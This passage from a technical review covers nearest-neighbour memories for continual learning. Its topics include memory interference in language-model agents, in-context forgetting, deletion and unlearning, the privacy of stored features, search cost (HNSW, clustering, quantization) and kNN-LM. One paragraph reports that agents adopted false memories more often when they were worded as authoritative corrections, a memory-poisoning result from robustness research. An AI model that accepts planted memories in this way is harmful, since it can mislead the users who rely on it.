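| Keyword | Conflicting | 34% | 100% | 34% |
| Vector | Unrelated | 82% | 81% | 66% |
| Vector | Repeated history | 48% | 79% | 38% |
| Vector | Conflicting | 54% | 74% | 40% |

Without any added memories, the agent was correct 84% of the time. Adding eight unrelated memories made almost no difference to accuracy with keyword search, while adding eight conflicting ones lowered it by 50 points. So the content of the memories mattered more than their number. In a separate test, Ding and colleagues increased the memory from 3 records to 135 without focusing on conflicts, and the share of updates that the agent adopted fell only from 51% to 46%.

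The table also distinguishes failures to retrieve the updated record from failures to use it. With keyword search and conflicting memories, the agent used the record correctly whenever it retrieved it, so all the failures came from the search. With vector search, the agent often failed to retrieve the record and sometimes ignored it when it did. The retrieval problem isn't specific to one encoder, since searches with three others also missed the updated record when the researchers added repeated or conflicting memories.

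Ding and colleagues define plasticity as the share of valid updates that the agent adopts. By this definition, a memory can lose plasticity even though every insertion succeeds and no weight changes. This loss did not always make old knowledge safer. The researchers also tested whether the agent kept an established preference after a passing exception, such as one night in an expensive hotel. Repeated history did not affect how often the agent succeeded, but conflicting memories reduced its success rate with the vector search from 92% to 54%.

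### Forgetting inside a prompt

Finding the right record is not always enough, because the language model still has to use it alongside everything else in its context. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (Li, Ding and Hu, 2026) analysed prompts that contain examples of several tasks in turn.

Their theory covers a simplified attention layer and tasks with linear rules, y = w_t · x. With many examples of each task, and under some simplifying assumptions about the inputs and the training, the model's prediction after t tasks approaches

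(1/t)(w_1 + … + w_t) · x

Suppose the first rule is y = 2x and the second is y = −x. For x = 1, the model predicts 2 after the first task and 0.5, the average of 2 and −1, after the second. The examples of the first task are all still in the prompt, but they now make up half of the average instead of all of it. Li and colleagues conclude that the model forgets because it reweights the tasks, not because it loses information. This is outvoting again, as one would expect given that attention resembles a neighbour average.

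For two tasks, their formula implies less forgetting when the later task is similar to the old one, although they also write that similar tasks cause more. For standardised inputs, the average squared change in the prediction approaches ‖w_1 − w_2‖²/4, which is 0 if the rules are identical. Forgetting is worst when the same input requires very different answers, as when the two kinds of user request collide.

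Li and colleagues then tested a real language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The prompt contained examples of classifying a sentence's sentiment as positive or negative, followed by examples of sorting news by topic. With one example of each task, accuracy on sentiment fell from 93.4% to 47.2% once the news example was added. With 19 of each, it fell from 92.2% to 53.6%. Guessing would get about 50%, so the model had lost nearly all its ability to classify sentiment, even though the sentiment examples were still in the prompt.

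The model is small and from 2024, and much larger models may easily separate two tasks this different. The result still shows that predictions can change even when the weights are frozen and the examples are intact.

### Time stamps, thresholds and task-aware search

Researchers have proposed several repairs for different causes. Time stamps help when an old record was once true. *MINTEval* (2026) tested models with questions about earlier states of affairs in short computer-generated stories. Accuracy declined the further back the questions went, and adding dates and times to both the facts and the questions substantially reduced the decline. This helped whether the model received retrieved passages or the whole story.

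A date shows which of two statements is newer, but not whether they describe the same fact. "Anna lives in Leeds" and "Anna has started renting in York" share few words, yet the second may make the first outdated. *StaleBench* (2026) tests systems on a stream of changing facts and compares time-aware searches with rules that overwrite or invalidate old records. It notes that such rules remove outdated facts only if the system recognises two statements as versions of the same fact. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026) notes a similar condition for the TOKI system, whose guarantees depend on a structured representation of the facts.

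*TEPA* (2026) provides some of that structure by giving each memory a key, such as a particular user preference, and a current value. When the value changes, the system revokes the old memory so that later searches ignore it. The paper finds that, after a reversal, an agent with a memory that only adds records can do worse than one with no memory.

Even an agent that notices a change may not act on it. *STALE* (2026) tested models on 400 scenarios in which new information implicitly contradicted an old memory. Models that recognised a memory as outdated did not always apply the new information, and questions based on the old fact easily misled them. When the paper's own system, CUPMEM, stores new information, it also checks which memories are still valid, and this substantially improved the results.

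A rule that favours updates can also make false updates more dangerous. Ding and colleagues gave agents an invalid memory in different wordings. Recency alone had almost no effect. When the memory was worded as a recent passing remark, agents accepted it 2% of the time with the keyword search and 0% with the vector search. When it was worded as an authoritative correction, those rates rose to 26% and 14%.

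Time stamps cannot resolve the collision in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, because both workflows remain correct. *MemConflict* (2026) tests such cases in a separate category, conditional conflicts, where the right memory depends on the circumstances.

A similarity threshold of 0.7, below which the system retrieves nothing, would probably have blocked most of the irrelevant lessons that Chen and colleagues' agents received before they had relevant ones. In their data, the closest match from another domain had an average similarity of about 0.56 to 0.63, while the closest match of the same kind had at least 0.77. The threshold could not have separated the two kinds of user request, which had similarities of 0.837 and 0.840.

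That requires a search that accounts for the task. The two kinds of request differ in whether the user has supplied every detail that a function needs. An agent could check this first, save the result with each lesson and search only the lessons that match. Chen and colleagues call for retrieval that uses more than similarity between queries, but their experiment does not test it. If a system knew the kind of task in advance, it could keep separate memories, but in these streams it had to identify the kind of task itself.

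Ding and colleagues tested a search that adapts to the state of the memory. It combines keyword and vector search, and a small classifier sets the weight of each using signals such as how many near-duplicates the memory contains and how far the two searches agree. The researchers trained one version of the classifier on ordinary cases and another on those cases plus examples of interference. In tests with conflicting memories, the extra training raised the share of correct answers by 11 to 61 percentage points across five datasets.

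The gain came from retrieving the updated record more often and ranking it higher, but conflicting records usually still reached the model. The classifier needed training for each dataset and did not transfer reliably between encoders. With three other encoders, it ranked updated records above conflicting ones slightly less often than a fixed mix of the two searches did, until the researchers retrained it.

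### Deleting a record on purpose

Sometimes forgetting is the aim. Article 17 of the European Union's data protection regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and a hospital might have to remove a patient's X-rays from a classifier. Removing an example's influence from a trained network, known as machine unlearning, is difficult because that influence is spread across the weights.

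A system with a nearest-neighbour memory can forget a record by deleting it. Geirhos and colleagues judged such deletion by three standard criteria for unlearning, using the photos from 64 new classes that they had added to their ImageNet memory. They report that deleting any of these photos is nearly instant compared with retraining, does not harm the remaining data, and makes the system forget the photo completely.

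Deleting a photo's record leaves the memory with exactly the records it would hold if the photo had never been added. If predictions depend only on the encoder and the current set of records, every prediction is then also the same.

The argument fails if anything else in the system depends on the deleted record. A system that stores class means has to correct the mean as well. For a class with n examples and mean μ, removing the vector z gives

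μ_new = (nμ − z)/(n − 1)

Other traces are harder to remove. Geirhos and colleagues gave less weight to unreliable photos, judging each one by its effect on other stored photos, so a deleted photo may already have affected the weights of its neighbours. ACM's k and projection network also depend on earlier photos. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* warns that when a language-model agent's source record is deleted, its influence may remain in summaries and procedures the agent derived from it.

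The same paper distinguishes deletion from suppression and invalidation. Suppression only makes the system less likely to retrieve a record, while invalidation marks a fact as no longer true but keeps it as history. Either may be enough to correct an answer, but the data remains in the memory.

The most serious exception is when the encoder was also trained on the photo, because deleting the record does not change the encoder's weights. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that unlearning remains difficult in that case. They suggest training the encoder on public, general-purpose data and keeping anything that may later need to be removed in the memory only.

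Doerrich and colleagues tested whether a medical classifier would still work after many records were deleted from its memory. They used the DINOv2 encoder, which had no specifically medical training, and a majority vote among ten neighbours. The memory held 5,232 chest X-rays or 10,015 photos of skin lesions. The researchers removed records at random, or repeatedly removed the record in each class that had contributed most to correct answers. Accuracy fell only slightly until very few records were left.

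A hospital could therefore probably honour many requests without ruining the classifier. But for the skin photos, accuracy is a weak measure of what the memory retains. About two-thirds of the training images show ordinary moles, so a memory that had lost most of its examples of rarer conditions could still score fairly well. On the X-rays, even the full memory reached only 89.9% accuracy, compared with 98.1% for a network trained specifically for the task.

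The experiment also measures how well the classifier performs after records are deleted, not how thoroughly it forgets a patient. If the hospital has ten X-rays of the same patient and deletes nine, the last one can still influence predictions. Finding all of a patient's records requires a link between each record and the patient, which a feature vector and label alone do not provide.

### What stored features can reveal

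Storing feature vectors instead of photos gives some protection, since nobody can view a list of numbers as a picture. But the vectors keep much of the information in the photos, which is why they are useful for classification. Someone who obtained a hospital's memory and had the same encoder could use it in several ways:

- They could encode a photo they already had and look for an exact match. A match would strongly suggest that the photo was in the memory, and the record's label might reveal the diagnosis.
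- They could link records of the same person, if the encoder places those pictures unusually close together.
- They could train a linear probe on public pictures to predict age or sex, and then apply it to the stored vectors.
- They could train a network on public pictures and their vectors to reconstruct approximate images from the stored ones.

How well each of these works depends on what the encoder preserves. An encoder that discards a detail protects it, but also makes the memory useless for any task that requires it. For many language-model agents, what the encoder preserves hardly matters, because their records contain readable text.

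Prabhu and colleagues point out that refusing to store data does not guarantee privacy either, because networks can memorise their training examples. They suggest using encoders with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect a result. If that limit applies only to the encoder's training, it protects the people in the training data but not a patient whose X-ray the hospital later adds to the memory. Protecting that patient would mean restricting access to the records or adding noise to the vectors, and the noise would make the distances between them less reliable.

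## Memory size and search cost

### Storage

A nearest-neighbour memory that keeps everything grows with every example, so someone has to pay for the space and for the time spent searching it. The space for the features is simple to work out:

bytes = records × numbers per vector × bytes per number

Most systems use 4 bytes for each number. The labels add only a few bytes per record.

| Memory | Records | Numbers per vector | Size |
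|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet training photos | 1.28 million | 1,024 | 5.2 GB |
| CLOC, with the projection used in ACM | 39 million | 256 | 40 GB |
| The largest memory in Geirhos and colleagues' tests | about 1 billion | 1,024 | 4.1 TB |

An ordinary laptop can hold the first of these in RAM, and a good workstation can hold the second. The third is too large for the RAM of most single servers.

When Prabhu and colleagues shortened their vectors from 512 numbers to 256, searching took half as much computation and accuracy hardly changed. At 128 numbers, accuracy dropped considerably.

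### Exact search

Exact search measures the distance from the query to every record, so a memory ten times larger takes ten times longer to search. For CLOC, one query needs about 10 billion multiplications (39 million × 256), and the processor must read all 40 GB. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Clustering Strikes Back*, put the effective memory bandwidth of a modern server at 300–350 GB per second. At that rate, reading the CLOC features would take about an eighth of a second per photo, and the billion-record memory about 12 to 14 seconds. A system can answer many queries in one pass through the records, so the queries share the reading, but each still needs its own multiplications.

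Exact search is practical for a memory the size of ImageNet. Nakata and colleagues loaded all their features, at most 5.3 GB, onto one graphics processor and compared each query with every record. Encoding the query took longer than searching. They expected problems at about ten times that size, when the features might no longer fit on the processor.

Some exact methods skip part of the comparisons, but they save much time only when the vectors have few dimensions, according to *Efficient and robust approximate nearest neighbor search* (Malkov and Yashunin, 2016). Larger memories therefore mostly use approximate search, which engineers judge by its search recall. If k is 10 and recall is 90%, the search misses one of the ten true neighbours on average and returns a slightly more distant record instead. This rarely matters in a vote among sparrows, since the substitute is probably a sparrow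 too. But if a new warbler has only one record, missing it matters a great deal because the memory holds no other example of that species.

### Following links: HNSW

Malkov and Yashunin's method, HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), arranges the records in layers. The bottom layer contains every record, and each layer above it contains a random sample of the one below. The usual settings put about one record in M into the next layer up, where M is the number of links a new record receives in each layer. A memory of 40 million records with M = 100 would have about 400,000 records in the second layer, 4,000 in the third and 40 in the fourth. Links join nearby records within a layer. The upper layers have few records, so their links cover long distances.

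A search works like a journey that starts on motorways and ends on side streets:

1. The search starts at a fixed record in the top layer.
2. It measures the distance from the query to every record linked to the current one, moves to the closest, and repeats this until no linked record is closer.
3. It drops to the next layer and continues from the same record.
4. In the bottom layer, it keeps a list of the closest records found so far, up to a set number called ef. It repeatedly takes the closest record whose links it has not yet followed and checks the records at the other end.
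5. It stops when the closest unexplored record is farther away than everything on a full list, and returns the k closest.

The number of layers grows with the logarithm of the number of records, while the work in each layer stays roughly the same. Going from one million records to ten million should therefore add about as much search time as going from 100 million to a billion.

The search can miss a near neighbour if it reaches a group of records whose links all lead farther from the query, while closer records are in another group. A larger ef makes this less likely but slows the search.

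Prabhu and colleagues measured the time that an HNSW memory added on a 16-core processor and found that it grew logarithmically with the number of records. At 40 million records, it was about 5 milliseconds according to their text and 8 according to a figure caption. The encoder, a ResNet50, took about 10 milliseconds per photo on a similar processor, so the memory added about 50% or 80% to the encoder's time. Either time is short enough for most uses.

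They also write that HNSW reduced the comparisons from 30 million to "a few hundred". This can't be literally true, because ACM retrieves 512 neighbours and has to measure the distance to each. With a list of about 500 records and up to 200 links from each, the real number is probably in the tens of thousands, which is still a tiny fraction of 30 million.

HNSW saves time but takes extra space. Lantern's *Estimating memory footprint of your HNSW index* explains that each record has up to 2 × M links in the bottom layer. Each link usually takes 4 bytes, so ZeroEntropy, a company that sells search technology, estimates about 8 × M bytes of links per record. It gives 16 to 48 as typical values of M, but Prabhu and colleagues used 100. Their links therefore take about 800 bytes per record, in addition to 1,024 bytes of features, and the CLOC memory grows from 40 GB to 71 GB.

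### Clusters and compressed codes

Another common design combines clustering, which reduces the number of comparisons, with product quantization, which shrinks the records.

For the clustering, a standard algorithm called k-means divides the records into groups and computes the centre of each. The system then keeps a list of the records in each group. When a query arrives, it finds the closest centres and searches only their lists. *Fast-MWEM* (2026) gives the approximate number of records it has to check:

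records × clusters searched / total clusters

With that paper's settings, a million records would form 2,000 clusters, of which the search opens ten. It compares the query with 2,000 centres and about 5,000 records, so about 7,000 vectors instead of a million. It misses any true neighbour in an unopened cluster. Opening more clusters reduces the misses but takes more time.

Product quantization replaces most of the detail in each vector with short codes:

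1. The system cuts every vector into equal pieces. A vector of 256 numbers might become 32 pieces of 8 numbers.
2. For each of the 32 positions, it runs k-means on a sample of records and keeps 256 typical pieces.
3. It replaces each piece of a record with the number of the most similar typical piece, which fits in one byte.

A record that took 1,024 bytes now takes 32, and the CLOC features shrink from 40 GB to about 1.2 GB. Searching is also quick. The system first measures the distance from each piece of the query to the 256 typical pieces for that position, which gives a table of 8,192 distances. It can then estimate the distance to any record by adding up 32 entries from the table:

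‖q − z‖² ≈ Σ ‖q_j − c_j(z)‖²

Here q_j is the j-th piece of the query, and c_j(z) is the typical piece that replaced the j-th piece of record z.

Compression rounds the features stored in each record. If a chiffchaff and a willow warbler differ only slightly in their features, their records may get the same code, which erases a distinction that the encoder had preserved. *Towards Enabling Distance-Based Memory Addressing* (2026), which tested collections of a billion records, found that the codes described the data less accurately as the collection grew, although this did not happen with one of its datasets.

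Systems can recover much of the accuracy lost to compression by keeping the full vectors on a solid-state drive. They use the compressed codes in working memory to find candidates, then read the full vectors of the best ones and rank them again. *NemoANN* (2026) reports that the codes for a billion records took about 32 GB, which many single servers can hold.

With such a design, shortening the codes further may slow the search instead of lowering recall. In one comparison in *RaBitQ-SSD* (2026), graph-based systems with codes cut from 108 bytes to 60 had to read 6.5 to 9.6 times as many pages from the drive per query to keep recall at 90%. The shorter codes gave rougher distance estimates, which led the search down more wrong paths.

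### Insertion and deletion

HNSW suits a memory that only grows. The system can insert a record without any training. It picks the record's highest layer at random, searches for the record's neighbours and links it to them in both directions. If a neighbour then has too many links, the system drops some of those links.

If many records of a new warbler species arrived together and each linked only to its closest neighbours, they might link only to one another, and searches starting elsewhere could fail to reach them. Malkov and Yashunin's rule considers candidates from the closest outwards and links to one only if it is closer to the new record than to any neighbour already chosen. This spreads the links in different directions and helps keep separate groups connected. Malkov and Yashunin also note that the random layers allow records to be added one at a time even when the kind of data changes.

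Deletion is harder, because many other records may link to the deleted one. Yamashita, Amagata and Matsui (2025) compared three methods in *How Should We Evaluate Data Deletion in Graph-Based ANN Indexes?*: marking the record as deleted and leaving it out of the results, removing the record with all its links, and rebuilding the whole graph from the remaining records. They kept 500,000 records in the memory and repeatedly replaced a batch of old ones with new ones. Marking was fastest, but search was most accurate after rebuilding, less accurate after removal and least accurate after marking.

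A test on one dataset replaced 100,000 records at a time and measured how often the ten search results included the true nearest record. This share settled at about 82% when old records were removed from the index, but kept falling when they were only marked as deleted. To stay above 84%, the system could mark only one batch before it had to rebuild the index.

*Graph-based Nearest Neighbors with Dynamic Updates via Random Walks* (2025) seems to contradict this. In its test of deleting 80% of a graph's records, marking kept recall higher than any of the repairs did, while removal without repair lost recall fastest. The two results probably differ because of how the search treats marked records. Yamashita and colleagues removed them after the search had finished, which left fewer usable results. A search that continues until it has enough unmarked records can keep its recall, but it spends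 time on marked ones, and the second paper did find marking slow and wasteful of memory. Like suppression, marking leaves the data in storage.

Clustered memories have no links to repair when records are added or deleted. To add a record, the system finds the closest centre, computes the code and appends it to that cluster's list. To delete one, it removes the code from the list. But the centres and typical pieces come from earlier data and stay fixed unless the system recomputes them. If a thousand photos of a new warbler fall into the same cluster, every search of that cluster slows down, and typical pieces learned from other birds may describe the warblers badly. Yamashita and colleagues mention two systems that respond by moving records between clusters. Recomputing the typical pieces requires encoding every record again from its full vector, which the system must have kept.

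### Ten billion records

The best recent figures on cost come from RedNote, a Chinese social network with over 300 million monthly users. Its engineers used to keep HNSW graphs in working memory for search, recommendations and advertising. Huang and colleagues found that these services needed only about a third to two-fifths of the speed the machines could deliver. RedNote was paying for the unused speed because it needed the machines' memory to hold the graphs.

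Their replacement, Helmsman, keeps cluster centres in working memory and the records on SSDs. They compared the two on ten billion records from RedNote's search service, with a target recall of 90% and using December 2025 hardware prices.

| | HNSW | Helmsman |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | 2.5 TB | 0.16 TB |
| SSD | none | 3.2 TB |
| Cost of memory and SSD | $20,000 | $1,900 |
| Queries per second | 23,000 | 19,000 |

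The saving comes from using SSD space, which cost $0.20 per gigabyte, instead of working memory, which cost $8. An HNSW graph would not have worked as well on SSDs because each step depends on the result of the previous one. The search has to wait for one read after another, and an SSD takes 100 to 1,000 times as long as working memory to respond. A clustered search selects the lists it needs at the start, so it can request them all together.

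Two details limit how far these figures apply to image classification. RedNote's ten billion records took only 0.6 TB, or about 60 bytes each, whereas a vector of 1,024 four-byte numbers takes more than 60 times as much. The services also retrieve 100 to 3,000 neighbours per query, which is especially slow with a graph on SSDs. Such graphs can be very fast when a query needs fewer neighbours. *NemoANN* averaged about 0.73 milliseconds per query at 90% recall on 100 million records. ACM retrieves 512 neighbours, so it is closer to RedNote's case.

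Average recall can also hide individual searches with low recall. An earlier clustered system used a fixed rule to decide how many clusters to open, and under that rule over 40% of queries fell short of the 90% recall target. Huang and colleagues trained a small model to choose the number for each query, and over 80% of queries then met the target at the same average recall. For a classifier, the average also would not show whether the queries that fell short all belonged to the same few species.

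RedNote rebuilds Helmsman's main index daily for search and more often for recommendations. Between rebuilds, new records go into a small separate index in working memory, and the system marks deleted ones. Each query searches both indexes. With four graphics processors, building an index of 100 million records takes less than an hour, compared with 9 to 12 hours without them. Ten billion records take 4 to 7 hours with the help of 10,000 processor cores.

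RedNote rebuilds its index partly because it keeps retraining its encoders, which changes every vector. A memory with a frozen encoder needs rebuilding only when insertions and deletions have degraded the index.

### Seventy-one years of video

Prabhu and colleagues illustrate their memory's low computing and storage requirements with a system that processes video at 30 frames a second and stores a record for every frame. They project that a 16-core server could keep up for 71 years, using about 900 GB of storage a year at a cost of roughly $20.

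The storage figure is right for the features alone. Thirty frames a second make 946 million records a year, which take 969 GB at 1,024 bytes each, or about 900 GB if a gigabyte means 2³⁰ bytes. The figure omits the graph's links, which add about 757 GB at the paper's setting of M = 100, for a total of 1.7 TB a year.

The price is a bigger problem. Twenty dollars a year corresponds to 2 cents per gigabyte, the most recent cloud storage price in their table, which dates from 2017. It is a price for disk space. HNSW depends on quick jumps between records, and *From HNSW to Information-Theoretic Binarization* (2026) notes that its speed requires the whole graph to be in working memory. Using Huang and colleagues' prices for the other two kinds of storage, one year of features and links would cost:

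| Storage | Price per GB | Cost of one year of video |
|---|---|---|
| Disk (2017) | $0.02 | $35 |
| SSD (December 2025) | $0.20 | $345 |
| Working memory (December 2025) | $8 | $13,800 |

The 128 GB of RAM in a desktop computer would be full in 27 days. Moving the graph to disk would make storage affordable again, but the measured search times would no longer apply.

Computing time looks less of a problem. After 71 years the memory would hold 67 billion records, about 1,700 times as many as in the largest measurement. If search time is proportional to the logarithm of the number of records, it would rise from 5 milliseconds to about 7, or from 8 to about 11. The encoder needs 10 of the 33 milliseconds available for each frame, which leaves 23 for the search. But the graph's 4-byte links can distinguish only 4.3 billion records, which the video would produce in four and a half years, so the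 graph would have to be changed long before the 71 years were up. Someone would also have to supply the correct label for every frame.

The projection is therefore wrong about cost by a factor of several hundred if the index stays in working memory. Their broader argument, that storing data is cheaper than training on it, still holds at the scale they tested. Storing the 71 GB for CLOC would cost about $570 even at the price of working memory, while they estimate that training a standard replay system on CLOC costs over $2,000.

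### What a larger memory buys

With a fixed encoder, Geirhos and colleagues found that ImageNet errors kept falling as the memory grew to about a billion records, most of them labelled by another network. For DINOv2 ViT-L14, they fitted this curve to the results for n records:

log₁₀(error in %) = 2.0704 − 0.9434 × log₁₀(log₁₀ n)

Equivalently, the error is about 118 divided by (log₁₀ n)^0.94, where n is the size of the memory. When n is a power of ten, log₁₀ n is the number of zeros in n, so the error is almost inversely proportional to the number of zeros. The table shows values from the curve.

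| Records | Error | Improvement from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 41.7% | |
| 10,000 | 31.8% | 9.9 points |
| 100,000 | 25.8% | 6.0 points |
| 1 million | 21.7% | 4.1 points |
| 10 million | 18.8% | 2.9 points |
| 100 million | 16.5% | 2.2 points |
| 1 billion | 14.8% | 1.7 points |

Adding 9,000 records to a memory of 1,000 removes nearly 10 points of error, while adding 900 million to a memory of 100 million removes less than 2. Halving the error once more would take over 10¹⁸ records by the same curve.

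Several things probably contribute to the diminishing return. The first few photos of a species cover its common poses and plumages, and most later ones resemble something already in the memory. A new photo helps only if it shows a rare case, and rare cases take a long time to collect. Even useful new records reduce the distance to the nearest one slowly if the features vary in many directions. Some errors also do not depend on the number of records, such as those caused by wrong labels or by species that the encoder cannot tell apart. If such errors exist, the curve can't hold indefinitely, because it does not level off above zero.

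The decline is also slower than the theory for smooth problems suggests. Under a rate such as n^(−2/(d+2)), every tenfold increase in n removes the same share of the remaining error. On the fitted curve, that share falls from 24% for the first tenfold increase to 10% for the last.

The choice of records can matter more than their number. A memory of ImageNet's 1.28 million training photos, with their original labels, has an error of 16.4% under rank voting. According to the curve, the mostly machine-labelled memory needs about 100 million records to do as well. The comparison is rough because the curve smooths over the individual measurements, but it is plausible because ImageNet's training and test photos come from the same source and are labelled by the same rules.

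The features of a billion records would take up 4.1 TB of working memory, which would cost about $33,000, compared with $42 for ImageNet's 5.2 GB. The larger memory reduces the error on ordinary ImageNet photos by about 1.6 points. It helped much more with drawings and paintings, so the money is better spent if the system has to recognise those. A larger encoder can also reduce the error.

### Keeping fewer records

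If most new records add little, a system may be able to do without many of them. In 1968 Peter Hart, who had proved the nearest-neighbour bound with Cover, published the condensed nearest neighbour rule, a method for choosing which records to keep. The system starts a new memory with one record, then classifies each of the others by its single nearest neighbour in the new memory. It adds a record only if the classification is wrong, and repeats the process until a full pass adds nothing.

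Suppose each record is a single number, with five sparrows at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 and five warblers at 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11. The new memory starts with the sparrow at 0. The system misclassifies the first warbler, at 7, as a sparrow, so it adds that warbler to the memory. On the second pass, the sparrow at 4 is closer to the warbler at 7 than to the sparrow at 0, so the system misclassifies it and adds it too. The system makes no mistakes on the third pass. The three stored records now classify all ten correctly, although the sparrow at 0 is no longer needed.

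The rule discards records from the interior of each class and tends to keep those near the borders. It also keeps mislabelled records, because their neighbours have different labels. It guarantees correct answers only for the records it started with, which is a serious weakness in continual learning, where a new class can appear in a region whose records were discarded. Suppose a new species arrives with a record at 2.6. A sparrow photo at 2 is 0.6 away from it and 2 away from the nearest remaining sparrow, so the system assigns the photo to the new species. The full memory would have answered correctly, because it still had a sparrow at exactly 2.

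Storing only the mean of each class reduces the memory for ImageNet from 5.2 GB to about 4 MB, but it discards all the variation within a class. On CLOC, this method did no better than guessing.

Storing several means per class is a compromise. Książek, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2025), in *FeNeC*, divide the features of each class into clusters with k-means and keep only the centres. A new photo gets its label from a weighted vote among the nearest centres. Instead of the ordinary distance, they use the Mahalanobis distance,

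d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where μ is a centre and Σ, the covariance matrix, describes how the features of that class vary together. A difference counts for less if photos of the class often differ in that way.

On CIFAR-100, with a frozen encoder trained on a larger version of ImageNet, plain class means reached 83.7% accuracy. FeCAM, an earlier method with one mean and one covariance matrix per class, reached 85.7%, and FeNeC reached 87.2% with 26 centres per class. The extra centres explain little of FeNeC's 1.5-point lead over FeCAM. When Książek and colleagues used a single centre and kept the other settings the same, accuracy fell by only about 0.4 points. On two of their other datasets, a single centre worked best.

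The method may not save any space either. With 768 features, each covariance matrix contains 768² numbers, or about 590,000. For 100 classes, the matrices and centres take 244 MB at 4 bytes per number, while the features of all 50,000 training photos would take 154 MB. FeNeC takes less space than storing every photo's features only when each class has more than 794 photos (768 + 26), or about half that if the system stores only one half of each symmetric matrix. Without the matrices, the centres take 8 MB, but average accuracy over the course of learning falls from 91.1% to 88.7%. Whichever distance it uses, the method discards individual photos, so an unusual one may barely affect the nearest centre.

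Geirhos and colleagues counted how often each record supported a wrong answer, and these counts offer another way to choose what to remove. Removing the 26,257 records that had done so at least 128 times raised the accuracy of rank voting from 83.6% to 83.7%. These records made up only 2% of the memory, so removing them saves little space.

Reducing the weight of unreliable records was more effective than removal and gave 84.1%. A record that contributed to v wrong answers has its vote multiplied by 1.75/(1 + v), while a record with no wrong answers keeps its full vote. One wrong answer reduces the vote to 0.88 of its full weight, ten reduce it to 0.16, and a hundred to 0.02. This saves no space, because every record stays in the memory.

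The count ignores how often a record helped, so a typical sparrow photo that supported a thousand right answers and ten wrong ones would still lose 84% of its vote. The counts also go out of date as the memory grows. A sparrow record that never caused an error may start to cause many once the memory includes a similar warbler, so the system would need to repeat the test periodically.

Nakata and colleagues suggest deleting the records that the system rarely consults. This form of eviction would free space with little effect on average accuracy, but it would affect rare species most. For example, the only record of a bird that appears once in ten years would be among the first deleted.

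## Nearest-neighbour memories in language models

### Looking up the next token

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, so prediction is a classification task with tens of thousands of classes. Existing text needs no manual labelling, because the correct class at each position is the token that comes next.

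In *Generalization through Memorization*, Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) used this to build kNN-LM, a language model with a nearest-neighbour memory. They ran a trained model once over a collection of text and saved one record per token. Each record's feature vector is the model's hidden state, a list of 1,024 numbers from its last layer that represents the text so far, and its value is the token that followed. For example, one record represents a sentence about operas that Gustav Mahler staged, up to the words "including Bizet's", and its value is "Carmen".

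To predict the token after a context x, the system compares the hidden state f(x) with the stored states z_i, retrieves the k closest and takes a softmax vote:

p_kNN(y | x) = Σ 1[v_i = y] exp(−d(z_i, f(x))) / Σ exp(−d(z_i, f(x)))

Here v_i is the token stored with z_i, and d is the squared straight-line distance. Both sums run over the k retrieved records, but the first counts only those with the token y. The system then mixes this distribution with the model's own:

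p(y | x) = λ p_kNN(y | x) + (1 − λ) p_LM(y | x)

If the model gives a token a probability of 0.1, the memory gives it 0.5 and the mixing weight λ is 0.25, the combined probability is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.2. In a test passage about a singer's first role in an opera by Bizet, the model gave "Carmen" a probability of 0.167 and the memory gave it 0.624, so the combined probability at the same weight is 0.28. The memory could not work alone because it gives a probability of zero to every token that the search did not return.

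### The original results

Khandelwal and colleagues measured perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that a system assigns to the correct tokens. A perplexity of 16 means that the system is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Their model had 247 million parameters. The rows below use different test texts, so only figures in the same row can be compared.

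| Text used for training | Text in the memory | Test text | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 (103 million tokens of Wikipedia) | The same | Wikipedia | 18.65 | 16.12 |
| 100 million tokens of Wikipedia | 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia | Wikipedia | 19.59 | 13.73 |
| 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia | Books | Books | 34.84 | 20.47 |

On WikiText-103, a second, temporary memory of the document being read lowered the figure further to 15.79, a record at the time.

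For the second row, the researchers also trained the same kind of model on all 3 billion tokens, and it reached only 15.17. Storing the text therefore worked better than training on it. But a larger network might have reversed the result, because a network this small can learn only part of what is in 3 billion tokens, while the memory keeps a record for each one.

The third row is the case most like adding a new bird species. The model was trained on Wikipedia and predicted books badly. Giving it a memory of books, with no change to its weights, closed about 63% of the gap to a model trained on books, which had a perplexity of 11.89. The best mixing weight was 0.65, compared with 0.25 on WikiText-103. The memory should count for more when the model has learned less about the subject, so someone has to set the mixing weight again for each new use.

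Unlike in image classification, increasing k kept helping, up to the 1,024 neighbours used. Squared distances probably give distant records very little weight. Perplexity also heavily penalises a near-zero probability for the correct token, and a longer list of neighbours is more likely to include that token.

### Why it helps on text the model has already seen

The gain in the first row of the table is surprising, because the memory contained only text the model had trained on. Perhaps the memory supplies details that the weights did not retain from training. Khandelwal and colleagues tested this by training a second network until it predicted every token of the training text perfectly. Mixing its predictions with the original model's lowered perplexity by only 0.1, compared with 1.9 for the memory, so memorising the text was not enough to produce the same gain.

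Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023), in *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, tested about ten explanations on a similar model. Its perplexity was 21.75 alone and 19.17 with a memory of its own training text. Three explanations held up:

- **A second view of the context.** The model's output layer reads the numbers at the very end of the network, while the memory uses numbers from slightly earlier. Xu and colleagues replaced the memory with an extra trained output layer that read the earlier numbers. It had one vector for each of 33,000 tokens, where the memory had nearly 150 million records, yet it recovered about 55% of the improvement.
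- **Approximate search.** Exact search gave a worse perplexity, 19.74. The researchers suspect that small errors in the search stop the system from fitting its own training text too closely.
- **Temperature.** Adjusting the softmax temperature improved perplexity by up to 3.7% in some versions. Part of the apparent benefit of approximate search also came from an unsuitable temperature.

Among the explanations they rejected were memorisation, the general benefit of averaging two models, and the memory's habit of ignoring unlikely tokens.

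So more than half of the gain on familiar text did not require stored records. The rest seemed to depend on them, since perplexity fell almost linearly as the memory grew from 5% to 100% of its full size. The finding also provides little evidence about new text, where the memory holds information that the weights lack.

### Rare words

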